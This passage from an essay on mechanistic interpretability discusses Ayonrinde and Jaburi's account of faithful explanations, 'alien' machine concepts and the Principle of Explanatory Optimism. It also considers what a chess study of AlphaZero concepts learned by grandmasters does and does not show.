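Hewitt and colleagues would consider the grandmasters' results only a start. They would want a word for each concept that players and the machine use in the same way, and that players can combine with other words. A coach could then say that an opening leads to too little of one concept and too much of another, without showing dozens of positions.

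### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

Both proposals assume that people can learn what machines have learned, given the right teacher or the right words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider what follows if they can't. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding its internal causes.

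Like Dhurandhar and colleagues, they hold that the best explanation depends on who receives it. It depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, the kinds of explanation that person finds easy, and what that person values. A researcher who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than one who only wants to adjust its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Dhurandhar and colleagues about what an explanation has to match. They consider an explanation faithful if it describes the steps the network goes through, with each stage corresponding to the activity in a layer. Whether an explanation meets this standard doesn't depend on who reads it. A grandmaster's ability to find AlphaZero's moves is therefore not enough. They would also want evidence that the grandmaster's account of a concept matches what AlphaZero computes.

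Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine's concept alien if people can't understand it even with effort, translation and good explanations. If alien concepts play a large part in a system's behaviour, people won't be able to understand much of that behaviour. They call the opposite view, which they state as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under the strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems. Under the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour of those systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research needs at least the weak form to be true, but they offer no argument that it is.

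The conjecture covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which is left for others to define. Until someone defines it, no discovery could clearly refute the conjecture, because its defenders could always say that a baffling system falls outside the class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to a result from computer science, that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, but people don't have enough of either. Someone who did one multiplication per second without a break would need almost 32 years to do a billion, and a large language model can need more than a billion to produce a single word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for notes, tools and concise explanations, which would help a great deal. But the more of the work the tools do, the less clear it is that the person is the one who understands.

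The chess study is a small piece of evidence for the optimists, since it suggests that at least some concepts new to people are not alien. It can't show how common alien concepts are, because the researchers chose concepts that a student could learn. The 97.6% they discarded weren't necessarily alien. Some may have been directions that don't correspond to any concept, and others may have been learnable with better examples or a different student.
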